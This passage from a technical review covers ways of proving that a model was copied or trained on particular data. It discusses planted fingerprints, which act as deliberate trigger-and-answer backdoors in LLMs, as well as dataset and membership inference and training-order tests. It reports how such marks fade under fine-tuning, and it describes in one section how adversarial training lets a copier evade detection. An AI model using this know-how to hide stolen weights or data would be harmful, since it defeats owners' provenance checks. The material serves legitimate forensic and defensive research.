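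2. The owner mixes these ten pairs with 50 ordinary instructions and answers, which keep the model from collapsing into nonsense, and fine-tunes the model on all 60. For a model with 13 billion parameters, this takes less than a minute on one graphics chip.
3. The owner releases the marked model and keeps the keys secret.
4. To test a suspect, the owner submits the keys and counts how many produce the answer. The share that do is the recall.

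An unmarked model has almost no chance of answering a jumble of characters with "hedgehog", so even a few such answers are strong evidence that a model was marked. In the paper's tests, marked models never gave this answer to ordinary prompts, but they sometimes gave it to jumbles that resembled a real key. After fine-tuning on one dataset, the larger LLaMA 2 model did so for 35.7 per cent of these similar prompts.

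The first version of the method did not survive further training well. The researchers fine-tuned 11 marked models for three passes over the data (epochs), on collections of 15,000 to 73,000 instructions or conversations. When the owner had planted the pairs by adjusting all the weights, recall afterwards was 32 to 44 per cent in ten of the models and 78 per cent in the eleventh.

A second version had perfect recall in all 11 models, but it requires the suspect's weights and tests only some of them. To plant the mark, the owner trains only the embedding layer, the table that converts each token into numbers, along with a small private add-on called an adapter. To test a suspect, the owner combines the suspect's embedding layer with the adapter and the rest of the owner's released model, then submits the keys. Many copiers will fine-tune with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a method that needs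 little compute because it freezes the original weights and trains small additions to them. This usually leaves the embedding layer unchanged, in which case the test always succeeds. A perfect score therefore shows only that the suspect's embedding layer still works with the owner's adapter, not whether the rest of the suspect retains anything.

For suspect models that can only be queried through an interface, the researchers improved the first version by placing each key inside a short conversation and training the model only on the answer. The model therefore no longer had to learn the key's random characters, which had probably been one cause of damage to its other abilities. The answer also depended on the whole key, a sequence that later training was unlikely to contain. They tested this version on four models, fine-tuning each separately on three datasets (Alpaca-GPT4, with 52,000 examples,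 and ShareGPT and Dolly, with 15,000 each) for three epochs. Recall was 100 per cent in 11 of the 12 combinations and 75 per cent in the other.

### When others repeated the test

Xu, Han and Xing (2025) got much worse results with the same method in *EverTracer*. They planted trigger-and-answer pairs in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and confirmed 100 per cent recall. They then fine-tuned the models with LoRA, for one epoch on Alpaca or two on ShareGPT or Dolly. Recall fell to zero in LLaMA 2 and Llama 3 on all three datasets, to between 25 and 50 per cent in Falcon, and to between 75 and 100 per cent in Mistral. The original paper had reported perfect recall in a LLaMA 2 model of the same size after three epochs.

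Chain & Hash, which pairs ordinary-looking questions with answers assigned by a hash function, did even worse. Its recall fell from at least 90 per cent to zero after fine-tuning in all four models. *PREE* (2025), which shares several authors with the *EverTracer* paper, also found recall near zero for both schemes after LoRA fine-tuning run until the loss stopped falling.

Several newer schemes insert the pairs by editing selected weights, and their developers report better survival. Recall of *PREE*'s own marks was above 92 per cent at first and stayed above 50 per cent after fine-tuning. In *FPEdit* (2025), average recall across four models and three datasets was 98.25 per cent after fine-tuning all the weights and 99.58 per cent after LoRA. *Construction-Driven Injection* (2026), which uses triggers that mix languages, reports that a 9-billion-parameter model retained 88.1 per cent of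 its marks after fine-tuning on Alpaca and 94.2 per cent after MathInstruct, a set of mathematics problems. The narrower mathematics data probably disturbed fewer of the weights that held the marks.

Nearly all of these figures come from researchers testing their own schemes. The contradictory results for Instructional Fingerprinting are a reason to discount the figures, since recall evidently depends on details such as how strongly the owner plants the pairs and how the copier fine-tunes. Before releasing a marked model, an owner should fine-tune it in several ways and measure how much of the mark remains.

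### Planting ordinary text

Trigger-and-answer schemes, like the 2023 Pythia study, miss memorisation too weak to make a model reproduce the exact words. EverTracer uses membership inference to detect the higher likelihood a model assigns to text it was trained on. The planted data can be any natural text; Xu, Han and Xing used news articles from two public collections, AG News and XSum.

The owner fine-tunes the model on 100 articles from one collection, for 10 or 20 epochs. The owner also makes a reference model by fine-tuning on 1,000 other articles from the same collection. To test a suspect, the owner makes ten altered versions of each planted article by having a small language model replace about 30 per cent of the tokens. A memorised article should be more probable than its altered versions by an unusually large margin:

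V(x) = log p(x) − average log p(altered versions of x)

score(x) = V(x) in the suspect − V(x) in the reference model

Suppose a planted sentence has a log-likelihood of −60 under the suspect model and its altered versions average −75, a margin of 15. If the corresponding figures under the reference model are −68 and −77, its margin is 9 and the score is 6. Subtracting the reference model's margin removes the part that comes from the original being better English than the altered versions. The paper prints V with the opposite sign but still counts high scores as evidence of memorisation, so anyone reimplementing the test should check the sign.

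The owner sets a threshold that at most 5 per cent of unseen articles from the same collection exceed, then reports the percentage of planted articles above it. Before fine-tuning, this figure was between 97 and 100 per cent. After fine-tuning, the figure for XSum articles stayed above 80 per cent in 11 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, but fell to 15 per cent in the other, Mistral after one epoch on Alpaca. The figure for AG News articles was below 40 per cent in five of the 12.

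Even if only 15 per cent of the planted articles exceed the threshold, that may be good evidence. About five of the 100 would exceed it if the suspect were unmarked. If that rate is accurate and the articles are independent, an unmarked model would reach 15 only about once in 7,000 tests. The owner should therefore calculate a p-value from the number of articles above the threshold rather than dismiss a low percentage as a failure. As with any held-out data, the owner must choose at random which articles to keep unseen.

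In LLaMA 2 marked with AG News, the test detected between 76 and 79 per cent of the planted articles after fine-tuning when it used the reference model, but only 12 to 16 per cent without it. The test's main practical drawback is that the owner needs exact token probabilities from the suspect model, which many commercial interfaces don't provide.

### Planting a body of knowledge

In *KinGuard*, Xu, Tian and colleagues (2026) designed a test that needs only the model's text answers. They invented two families with six members in total, gave each person an occupation, character traits, habits and relatives, and generated more than 300 short narratives about them. They trained the model on these narratives alone for 300 epochs.

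To test a suspect model, the owner gives it the first half of each planted narrative and measures how many word sequences its continuation shares with the real second half. The owner does the same with control texts that were never planted. The final score is the chance that a randomly chosen narrative shows more overlap than a randomly chosen control text, so 50 per cent means no detectable difference. An unmarked LLaMA 2 scored 55 per cent and the marked models scored 100 per cent.

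According to the paper, the mark lasts because the model absorbed a connected set of facts. But the test measures overlap in wording, so the model may instead have memorised the narratives after training on them 300 times. Asking it about the family in new words would help to distinguish the two explanations. The narratives are also not fully independent, because more than 300 of them describe the same six people. Treating each as separate evidence would make the p-value too small.

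The table below compares the schemes in the two models that both papers used, LLaMA 2 (7 billion parameters) and Llama 3 (8 billion). All fine-tuning used LoRA and ran for two epochs, except that Xu, Han and Xing ran one epoch on Alpaca. Each cell gives the percentage for LLaMA 2, then for Llama 3.

| Scheme | Score expected without a mark | Before | After Alpaca (52,000 examples) | After ShareGPT (6,000) | After Dolly (15,000) |
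|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructional Fingerprinting | About 0 | 100 / 100 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Chain & Hash | About 0 | 90 / 100 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| EverTracer, AG News | 5 | 98 / 100 | 79 / 19 | 76 / 19 | 78 / 38 |
| EverTracer, XSum | 5 | 100 / 100 | 96 / 96 | 98 / 96 | 97 / 91 |
| KinGuard | 50 | 100 / 100 | 69 / 81 | 98 / 80 | 62 / 73 |

The scores are not on a common scale. KinGuard's 62 per cent in LLaMA 2 after Dolly is only seven points above the unmarked model, while EverTracer's 19 per cent in Llama 3 is nearly four times what an unmarked model should produce. KinGuard did better in a third model, Qwen2.5, where its score never fell below 92 per cent. Instructional Fingerprinting also partly survived in Qwen2.5, with recall between 12.5 and 87.5 per cent.

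The two papers have the same first author and report identical results for the older schemes in LLaMA 2 and Llama 3, so the second should not count as independent confirmation of the first. Their shared finding that ordinary text outlasts trigger-and-answer pairs is still plausible, because traces lasted longer with repetition in earlier experiments on forgetting, and both newer schemes repeat their planted text many times.

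Merging damaged the newer schemes less than fine-tuning did. Xu, Han and Xing merged a marked Mistral model with Mistral's instruction-tuned version. EverTracer still worked when the marked model made up a tenth of the mixture, whereas Chain & Hash weakened considerably even when it made up seven-tenths. KinGuard's score stayed near 100 per cent when its developers merged a marked LLaMA 2 with a mathematics model.

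None of this evidence comes from training on the scale of Cursor's Composer 2. The largest fine-tuning set used to test Instructional Fingerprinting, EverTracer and KinGuard contained 73,000 conversations. These tests simulate a small company adapting a model for its own use, and the results may not hold for continued pretraining on billions of tokens.

### Choosing between unpublished and planted data

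Unpublished data costs the owner nothing extra, leaves the model unchanged and can expose copies of a model already in circulation. However, an owner who trained only on public text has no such data. The owner must also be able to show that the data stayed private. If a supplier sold the same images to a competitor, or a contractor kept a copy, the competitor's model could have learned from them without anyone copying weights. If the data is later published, any model trained after that date could also have learned from it, so the owner should record when and to whom the data became available.

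Planting has to happen before release, so it can't help an owner who discovers a copy of an unmarked model. It can also affect the model's performance. The first version of Instructional Fingerprinting noticeably lowered scores on standard benchmarks, which is partly why its developers changed the format of the keys. With EverTracer, planting XSum articles did negligible harm, while AG News articles had a clearer effect that the researchers could reduce by adjusting the number of articles and training epochs. KinGuard's marked models scored slightly higher than the originals on average across 12 benchmarks.

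A planted mark is useful only while it is secret, because a copier who learns the keys can block them or train the model to stop responding. Testing a suspect through its interface risks exposing the keys, since the operator can record the queries. The keys used in Instructional Fingerprinting are also conspicuous. Xu, Han and Xing used an independent language model to measure the keys' perplexity, which is higher for stranger text. The keys scored 1,048, compared with 48 and 166 for ordinary instructions from two datasets. EverTracer's articles scored 22 and 38, so a filter for strange input would be unlikely to catch them.

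An owner who expects more than one dispute should plant more items than a single test requires and reserve some for later. Depositing a dated record of the items with a third party before release protects the owner against accusations of inventing them afterwards and makes it harder for anyone else to falsely claim the model.

Planted data can also identify which customer passed a model on, if each customer received a different mark. Fine-tuning a separate copy for each customer would be expensive, so Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt2Fingerprint*, trained a generator that turns a written description of a trigger and answer into the required changes to the weights. Between 96 and 100 per cent of its marks worked at first, and most models kept nearly all of them after three epochs of fine-tuning on Alpaca or on medical conversations. A mark counted as working if the trigger made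 the model's output significantly more similar to the planned answer (p < 0.05), which is a looser standard than exact recall. That threshold is too lenient for a single trigger to support an accusation, so an owner would need several triggers per customer.

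## Comparing training data with held-out data

An owner who planted nothing in a model, and has nothing as distinctive as the bamboo characters, can still test a suspect model with ordinary training examples. Dataset inference, which Maini and colleagues first designed for image classifiers, checks whether the suspect model behaves differently on those examples than on held-out ones.

### Measuring the distance to the decision boundary

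A classifier divides the space of possible images into regions, one or more for each label. The borders between them are its decision boundaries. Training tends to push these boundaries away from the training images, because that makes the model more certain of their labels. Images left out of training have no such effect, so on average they lie slightly closer to a boundary. The test looks for this difference in three steps:

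1. The owner measures 30 distances for each image. With full access to a model, a gradient search called MinGD looks for the smallest change to the image that produces a chosen wrong label. It does this for ten wrong labels and three ways of measuring the size of a change. If the model returns only labels, the owner uses Blind Walk, which adds noise to the image in a random direction, step by step, until the label changes or 50 steps have passed. It makes ten such walks with each of three kinds of noise.
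2. The owner takes these measurements on its own model, where it knows which images were in the training set. It uses them to train a regressor, a small network that turns the 30 distances into one score, lower for training images than for others.
3. The owner repeats the measurements on the suspect, using a few training images and an equal number of held-out ones, and converts them to scores with the same regressor. A one-sided t-test then gives the probability that chance alone would make the training images score this much lower.

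Blind Walk usually gave stronger evidence than MinGD, although it needs much less access. Maini and colleagues suggest that MinGD's gradient search finds the nearest weak spot in the model, and even a well-memorised image can have one close by. Blind Walk's random directions give a better idea of the typical distance. However, Blind Walk can take up to 30,000 queries for 100 images, and each query shows a noisy version of a private image to whoever runs the suspect model.

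### Why weak evidence adds up

Maini and colleagues explain the value of pooling with a simple linear classifier. Each example has a label y, either +1 or −1, some features that reveal the label, and D further features that are pure noise with variance σ². The classifier passes once over m training examples. Its weights on the noise features end up as the sum of every example's noise, multiplied by that example's label, so each training example leaves a little of its own noise in the weights. This raises its margin, which is the label multiplied by the classifier's output:

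average margin of training examples − average margin of new examples = Dσ²

With 50,000 training examples and 900 noise features, the gap is 900σ². But the margins of individual examples vary with a standard deviation of about 6,700σ², so a single margin says almost nothing about whether the example was in the training set. The paper gives the success rate of guessing from one example as

1 − Φ(−√(D/2m))

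where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. This formula gives 0.538, but the paper prints 0.526. The discrepancy probably arises because the formula describes a slightly easier task, picking the training example out of a pair. Someone who sees one example and applies the best possible threshold is right with probability Φ(½√(D/m)), or 0.527, which is close to the printed figure. Both are barely better than tossing a coin.

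Averaging over 50,000 training examples and 50,000 new ones leaves the gap at 900σ² but reduces the standard deviation of the difference to about 42σ². The pooled test then gives the wrong answer with a probability of around 10⁻²⁶.

That near-certainty depends on using the entire training set. Szyller, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Dataset Inference*, derive the error rate when the owner reveals only k examples:

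1 − Φ(√(kD) / (2√(2m)))

With ten examples, the linear test is right about 56 per cent of the time, and reaching 99 per cent takes about 2,400. Testing real image networks takes far fewer examples, presumably because they memorise their training images more strongly than this classifier does.

By the same arithmetic, such a test needs more examples as traces fade. If the average scores of training and held-out examples differ by a tenth of a standard deviation, the owner needs about 1,100 examples of each kind for an even chance of a p-value below 0.01. If further training halves the difference, the number rises to about 4,300. In the Pythia model whose memorisation of a batch fell to between a quarter and a third of its peak, the same evidence would take 9 to 16 times as many texts as at the peak. The owner can compensate for fading by using more examples, until there are none left or the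 owner is unwilling to reveal more.

### Results on image classifiers

The main experiments used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, sets of small photographs with 10 and 100 classes respectively. Each set has 50,000 training images. The table gives approximate p-values for tests in which the owner revealed ten training images.

| Suspect model | CIFAR-10, MinGD | CIFAR-10, Blind Walk | CIFAR-100, MinGD | CIFAR-100, Blind Walk |
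|---|---|---|---|---|
| The owner's own model | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴² | 10⁻¹⁶ | 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| Fine-tuned copy | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻²⁷ | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Distilled on the owner's training images | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻² | 10⁻⁵ |
| Distilled on artificial images | 10⁻² | 10⁻² | 10⁻² | 10⁻² |
| Trained on the labels the owner's model returned | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻² | 10⁻¹ |
| Trained on the probabilities it returned | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻² | 10⁻¹ |
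| Different architecture, same training images | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Independent model | 1 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 1 |

At a threshold of 0.05, the test missed only the two copies made by querying the CIFAR-100 model, and only when it used Blind Walk. Revealing up to 50 images brought the p-value below 0.01 in most cases.

The most extreme p-values, such as 10⁻⁴², should not be taken literally, and an expert witness who quoted one would be easy to rebut. They rely on the t-test's assumption that scores follow a bell curve far beyond the range that ten images can confirm. A test based on reshuffling the 20 images could never give a p-value below about 5 × 10⁻⁶, because there are only 184,756 ways to divide them into two groups of ten.

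The fine-tuned copies are the closest match to a copy in a provenance dispute, but five epochs on images chosen for their likeness to CIFAR-10 were a mild test of whether the evidence survives. The labels were the predictions of the owner's model, so the training mostly taught the copy to keep giving the same answers. The Blind Walk evidence still weakened, and it weakened more for CIFAR-100, although the copier used the same images for both. Images less like the original training data may erase traces faster, but the two datasets differ in too many ways to be sure. Adapting the model to a new task with new labels would be a much harder test.

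The test flagged the model in the row for a different architecture, which contained none of the owner's weights but had trained on the same images. Maini and colleagues found the same with ImageNet, a large public collection of photographs. They treated one ImageNet model as the owner's and got p-values of around 10⁻³ or lower for AlexNet and Inception V3, two networks trained separately on that collection. Dataset inference therefore detects use of the data, and it supports a claim of copied weights only if nobody else could have trained on the same examples.

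Sharing part of the data is enough to produce a positive result. In a test on photographs of house numbers, adding 30 per cent of the owner's images to a rival's own training set lowered the p-value from 0.31 to 0.008.

### False alarms in independent models

Szyller and colleagues found that the control experiment was flawed because the independent model had trained on the official CIFAR test images, which the owner was also using as held-out data. Held-out images tend to lie further from the decision boundaries of a model that has memorised them, so a false accusation was less likely in this experiment than it would be against a real competitor's model.

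A fairer control divided the CIFAR-10 training images at random into two halves of 25,000. One half was used to train the owner's model and the other to train an independent model, while the official test images remained the held-out set. With ten revealed images and Blind Walk, the independent model got a p-value of about 10⁻⁸, low enough to wrongly identify it as a copy. The p-value for CIFAR-100 was about 10⁻². Revealing more images, up to 100, made the evidence against the independent model look stronger. Neither a larger regressor nor one trained on more varied data solved the problem.

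Szyller and colleagues also give two proofs that false positives can occur. The first applies the linear classifier and error formula above to data with a weak signal and a lot of noise, where a classifier can be accurate only if it has few noise features. With ten such features and 50,000 training examples, the chance of accusing an independent model is 31 per cent even if the owner reveals 10,000 examples. But this result assumes that the owner accuses whenever the gap passes a fixed threshold. A t-test requires a larger gap when there are fewer examples, so with a weak signal it should return "inconclusive" and miss real copies, without accusing more innocent models.

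The second proof shows that two neural networks trained on separate data from the same source will, with probability at least one half, have average margins within some distance ε of each other. But ε grows with the network's depth, width and weights, so the bound may be too loose to be useful in practice. Similar margins would also make a real copy hard to identify, which is a different failure from accusing an innocent model.

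The experiment is harder to rebut than the proofs. The independent model had trained on neither the owner's images nor the held-out ones, so something other than memorisation must have made it respond differently to the two sets. One possible cause is that the official training and test sets were put together differently. A held-out set drawn at random from the same 50,000 images would have ruled this out. Before accusing anyone, an owner without such a set should at least run the test on several models known to be independent, trained on similar data but not on the held-out examples.

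### Hiding training images from Blind Walk

Szyller and colleagues also showed how to evade the test. Blind Walk measures how much noise it takes to change a label, so a copier can use adversarial training, which makes labels harder to change. At each step, the training program alters the images slightly so that the model mislabels them, then trains the model to label the altered versions correctly. This changes the margins around all images and nearly removes the difference between training and held-out images.

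The resulting models had trained on the owner's entire dataset, yet their p-values were 0.15 on CIFAR-10 and 0.43 on CIFAR-100. Using up to four times as many steps in Blind Walk did not restore the evidence. The models' accuracy fell from 92 to 86 per cent on CIFAR-10 and from 73 to 60 per cent on CIFAR-100. Szyller and colleagues expect newer adversarial training methods to reduce this loss, and suggest that a copier with more data could recover some of the accuracy by fine-tuning.

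This copier had stolen the data and trained a new model from scratch. Szyller and colleagues say the finding does not apply to someone who took only the weights, because that person may lack suitable data for adversarial training. A copier with plenty of similar images could still distil the stolen model into a new one and train the new one adversarially. It is also unclear from the experiments whether MinGD, which an owner could use if a court ordered access to the weights, would have detected the evasion.

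### From images to text

Researchers have since adapted dataset inference to other kinds of model, including image encoders that learn without labels and image generators. Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Dataset Inference*, adapted it to language models by replacing distances with 52 membership scores for each text. Some are versions of the log-likelihood. Others measure how much the likelihood falls after someone adds typing errors or swaps in synonyms, compare the suspect with a reference model, or divide the text's perplexity by its size after compression. The researchers found that no single score worked on every kind of text, so the test chooses a combination for each case:

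1. The owner supplies texts from the training data and held-out texts from the same source, and divides both groups into halves, A and B.
2. The examiner calculates the 52 scores for half A on the suspect model, and fits a linear regression that separates training texts from held-out ones.
3. The examiner applies the regression to half B and runs a t-test on the results.
4. The examiner repeats the procedure with ten different random divisions and combines the p-values.

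The test needs token probabilities from the suspect model, which a court or other neutral party would obtain under the paper's proposal. The regression is also trained on the suspect's own outputs, unlike in the image version, which uses a model whose training data are known. It will therefore pick up any consistent difference between the two groups of texts, such as their dates, subjects or formatting. If half B contains the same difference, it will appear in the t-test as evidence of training.

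The researchers tried the method on the Pythia models, using 20 parts of the Pile, the public dataset used to train those models. Each part came with held-out texts from the same source. With 1,000 training texts and 1,000 held-out texts, the test detected the training data in all 20 parts, often with p-values of 10⁻³⁰ or lower. For more than half of the parts, about 100 texts were enough. Detection was easier in larger models and in those whose training data contained duplicates. When the researchers compared two groups of held-out texts, which should show no difference, every p-value was above their threshold of 0.1.

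The 0.1 threshold is strict because the combined p-value, 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₁₀), falls below 0.1 only if the ten individual values average about 0.01 or less. This helps to explain why 20 comparisons gave no false alarms, when a test with a true error rate of 10 per cent would give two on average.

As with ImageNet, the test would probably also flag an independent model trained on the same public data. The researchers tested the original models, not derived ones, so their results don't show how much further training the evidence would survive.

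### Finding a fair comparison

This test is valid only if the held-out texts are like the training texts in every respect except training. *LLM Dataset Inference* shows how easily this condition fails. An earlier membership test had appeared to work on Wikipedia articles. It compared articles from a model's training data with newer ones written after that data was collected, and ranked a random training article above a random newer one about 70 per cent of the time. When the researchers replaced the training articles with equally old ones that the model had never trained on, the result stayed at about 70 per cent, so the test had been detecting the articles' age. When both groups came from the same period, it scored about 50 per cent, which is what guessing would give.

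Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that membership tests often flag examples that were not used in training but closely resemble some that were. They imagine an auditor presenting such a test in court, and the accused company discrediting it by showing how many of these similar examples it flags. They conclude that the tests can identify the kind of data a model memorised, but not reliably the exact examples.

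Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, on your data, make a more general objection. To know how often a test accuses innocent models, one would have to know how this particular model would have behaved without the disputed data. Nobody outside the developer has the rest of the training set, and retraining a large model many times would cost too much in any case. They reject three common substitutes:

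- Newer texts differ from older ones in subject and style, as the Wikipedia test showed.
- Texts from just before and just after the date when data collection stopped are more alike, but developers' stated dates are unreliable. A developer may also have collected a particular source much earlier, in which case none of the disputed texts were in the training set.
- An author's unpublished drafts, which *LLM Dataset Inference* had suggested, are usually less polished than the published version. Publication also changes what other people write.

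Zhang and colleagues illustrate the last point with a hypothetical example. Suppose J.K. Rowling had chosen her hero's name at random, with "Leo Osborne" as likely as "Harry Potter". Even with a random choice, the "Leo Osborne" version would be unsuitable as held-out text. A model that had never trained on the novels would still assign "Harry Potter" a much higher probability, because it would have learned the name from reviews, encyclopaedia articles and fan sites. The test would therefore falsely indicate that the developer had used the book, even if the developer had carefully removed it from the training data.

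Zhang and colleagues accept evidence from a random choice that had no influence on the rest of the training data. For example, an author can hide a randomly chosen canary in a web page. The false positive rate is then at most k/|X|, where |X| is the number of candidates and k is the lowest rank that counts as a match. With 1,000 candidates and k = 10, the limit is 1 per cent. Zhang and colleagues also accept statistical watermarks, which are faint patterns in word choice set by a random key, and word-for-word recall of long, unusual passages.

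A model's owner is in a much better position than a novelist, because the owner can set aside a random tenth of the documents before training and keep both the division and the held-out tenth secret. As with a shuffled training order, an independent model can then match the owner's division only by chance, even if it trained on every document. This protection fails if the owner publishes the training portion and others train on that alone, as they can with the Pile. An owner who held nothing back has to rely on the training order instead.

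### When a random split still fails

A statistical test that counts the evidence wrongly can give a false result even when the data is split at random. In *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data*, Zhao, Maini and colleagues (2025) shuffled one blogger's posts on related subjects into three groups. They fine-tuned a Pythia model on the first group for one epoch, then ran the 2024 test with the second group as the supposed training data and the third as held-out data. The model had trained on neither of these, but the test classified the second group as training data in all five versions of the experiment, with p-values of 0.002 or less.

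Zhao and colleagues blame differences in content between posts. They found that a small classifier could tell the two groups apart slightly better than chance, and generally did better when they took more passages from each post. This suggests that the t-test uses the wrong unit of evidence. It treats each passage as independent, but passages from one post share a subject and vocabulary, so the test counts a few chance differences between posts many times.

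An examiner can correct for this by reshuffling whole posts between the two groups and repeating the full test, including the regression, perhaps 1,000 times. The p-value is the proportion of shuffles that give a difference at least as large as the real one. This should work for any documents the owner divided at random, provided near-copies of a document stay together.

Zhao and colleagues propose generating held-out data for people who have none. They train a generator on part of the disputed data to complete passages from their openings. Its completions of other passages serve as the held-out texts, and the real endings of those passages are the texts under test. They chose this method over asking GPT-4 to paraphrase the originals because words such as "remarkable" and "moreover" make the paraphrases easy to identify. A classifier that only counted words ranked the real and paraphrased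 texts correctly 76.2 per cent of the time, and a small neural network reached 99.0 per cent.

Some differences remain even then, so the researchers train two more classifiers to tell real endings from generated ones. The first uses only the text, while the second also uses the suspect model's membership scores. If the second does significantly better, they treat this as evidence that the model was trained on the real text. Zhao and colleagues report high detection rates and few false positives on material ranging from one author's blog to Wikipedia.

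The method assumes that an independent model's scores would not help the second classifier. This may be wrong, because language models' likelihoods are useful for recognising machine-written text. Even if a suspect had never trained on the disputed data, its scores could contain information that the first classifier missed. An examiner should therefore run the same procedure on independent models of similar quality and check that their scores give no comparable improvement. Random held-out documents are still preferable if the owner has them.

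### Tests on fine-tuned language models

Recent tests on fine-tuned models check whether a company trained a model on someone's data without permission. This is similar to testing a model's origin, but the disputed data usually come last in training, so the model has had little chance to forget them. A copier fine-tunes the model after it has been trained on the owner's data, so success in these tests does not show that the evidence would survive the copier's fine-tuning.

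A poor comparison can hide real training. In *Auditing Data Provenance in LLM Fine-tuning via Intrinsic Distributional Fingerprints*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on 7,000 conversations from an online clinic. They then applied a standard membership test, using medical conversations written by ChatGPT as the comparison. The test rated the ChatGPT text as more likely to be training data, because machine-written text is easier to predict and this outweighed the effect of training.

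An alternative method needs only the suspect model's text answers. The examiner starts with blank or neutral prompts, turns the answers into further prompts, and collects about 2,000 outputs. The examiner then scores how similar the outputs are to the owner's data, from 0 to 1, based on the characteristic words and range of subjects in each. The examiner reports a match if the lower end of the score's 95 per cent confidence interval is above 0.5.

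Huang and colleagues fine-tuned three models, with 2.8 to 8 billion parameters, on medical and legal text. Their method identified 95.62 per cent of the models trained on the owner's data and wrongly flagged 4.38 per cent of unrelated cases. It also worked when the trainer had first paraphrased the data or had distilled the fine-tuned model into another. In a separate trial with GPT-4.1 nano fine-tuned through OpenAI's commercial service, the owner's data scored above 0.76 and unrelated data scored about 0.42.

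These error rates are probably too low, because they are averages over a range of thresholds that the researchers selected using the same datasets, and each type of text had only one unrelated source for comparison. The confidence intervals for the weakest true match (0.513 to 0.602) and the most difficult unrelated case (0.462 to 0.526) also overlapped.

The method also counts unseen text from the owner's source as a match. One dataset contained Delaware court judgments, which were compared with Arizona judgments as the unrelated source, and "Delaware" was among the most distinctive words. A company that had lawfully trained on other Delaware judgments could therefore be flagged. The score shows that a model's output resembles a particular source. This helps in deciding whom to investigate, but it does not establish that the model trained on particular records.

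*Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) also describes a test that needs only a model's text answers. The paper reports that the test failed only when the trainer had used less than half of the disputed dataset, a case it describes as unsuitable for dataset inference. That exception matters to an owner because a rival who takes a third of a valuable collection may still have taken a great deal.

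## Testing for the order in which the data was seen

Kuditipudi and colleagues test whether the suspect model, like the owner's, gives slightly higher likelihood to texts that came later in the owner's training. The test needs no held-out data because it compares the training examples with one another. They call it palimpsestic membership inference, after the palimpsest, a reused parchment on which older writing shows faintly beneath the new.

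### From a training log to a correlation

The owner needs a training record that lists the texts and the step at which the model trained on each. The test then runs as follows:

1. The owner draws a random sample of sequences from the record. For the Pythia models, Kuditipudi and colleagues used 100,000 sequences of 64 tokens.
2. The owner obtains the log-likelihood of each sequence under the suspect model.
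3. The owner subtracts the log-likelihood of the same sequence under a reference model.
4. The owner ranks the sequences twice, by this score and by training step, and computes the Spearman correlation between the two rankings.
5. The owner converts the correlation into a p-value.

With n sequences and no ties, the Spearman correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

where dᵢ is the difference between the two ranks of sequence i. It is 1 if the rankings are identical and close to 0 if they are unrelated. Suppose an owner tests only five sequences and lists them from earliest to latest. Their scores, counted from the lowest, rank second, first, third, fifth and fourth. The differences are 1, 1, 0, 1 and 1, their squares add up to 4, and ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Because the formula uses only ranks, a few texts with extreme scores cannot dominate the result.

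### Why the p-value holds whatever the data contains

The calculation treats the suspect's scores as fixed and the training order as random. If the suspect is independent of the owner's training run, its scores contain no information about how the texts were shuffled, so every order is equally likely. Statisticians call this property exchangeability.

In the example there are 120 ways to deal five positions to five texts. Eight of them give a correlation of 0.8 or more, so the p-value is 8/120, or about 0.067. Nobody could list all the deals for 100,000 texts, but an examiner can redeal the numbers at random m times and calculate

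p = (1 + number of redeals with a correlation at least as high as the real one) / (m + 1)

For an independent model, the real correlation and the m correlations from random reorderings are interchangeable, so the real one has a 1 in m + 1 chance of ranking first. If none of 999 reorderings matches the real correlation, the p-value is 0.001. The formula in the paper's pseudocode gives a p-value that is too low by 1/(m + 1) and can be zero, so an implementation needs to add that term.

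The argument requires no assumption about the texts. They may include proverbs or computer code, and the suspect may have trained on every one of them. These factors affect the likelihood of particular texts, but the shuffle scattered those texts at random over the whole run. Differences between texts still add noise, which can hide a faint trace. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) used the published training data of open models to count how many copies of a text each model had trained on. Between one copy and 1,000, the membership signal in the loss stayed flat within the noise, swamped by differences between sentences. The training-order test faces the same noise, but because the noise is unrelated to the order, it averages out over a large enough sample.

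An earlier test, which measures how often two models give the same output, can find independent models more alike than a model and its copy. Kuditipudi and colleagues applied it to two Pythia models with 1.4 billion parameters, trained in separate runs, one on the standard Pile and the other on a version with near-copies removed. The two matched on 80 per cent of outputs, while the standard model and a fine-tuned copy of it matched on only 77 per cent. The earlier test therefore classified the two independent models as related, with a p-value of about 10⁻⁵. The training-order test gave a p-value of 0.15 for the standard model against the other model's training order, and 7 × 10⁻⁹ for the fine-tuned copy against the standard model's order.

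### Conditions an examiner should check

Developers often train in phases, for example on general web text and then on a smaller, more selective collection. The order of the phases is not random, so the owner has to run the test within a single phase whose data it shuffled.

A low p-value connects the suspect with the training order, but not necessarily with the owner's weights. The Pythia developers trained every size of model on the same data in the same order, so the test cannot show which size a suspect came from. An early version of the deduplicated 2.8-billion-parameter model, which seems to come from a separate training run, also matches the deduplicated order, with a p-value of 3 × 10⁻⁷⁹. If an owner has published the order, someone else could have trained a model from scratch on the same batches. If the order is private, the main remaining risk is that two developers shuffled the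 same public dataset with the same software and the same random seed.

Repeated texts are a less obvious problem. When a sequence occurred several times in training, Kuditipudi and colleagues labelled it with the last step at which it occurred, so text with many copies tends to have a late label. Such text is also common on the web, so it tends to be likely under any model. An independent model could therefore show a small positive correlation between label and likelihood. Subtracting a reference model's scores should remove most of this correlation, and the paper's results for independent models show no sign of it. But a test with millions of samples can detect a correlation of 0.002, so an examiner in a serious dispute should leave out repeated sequences.

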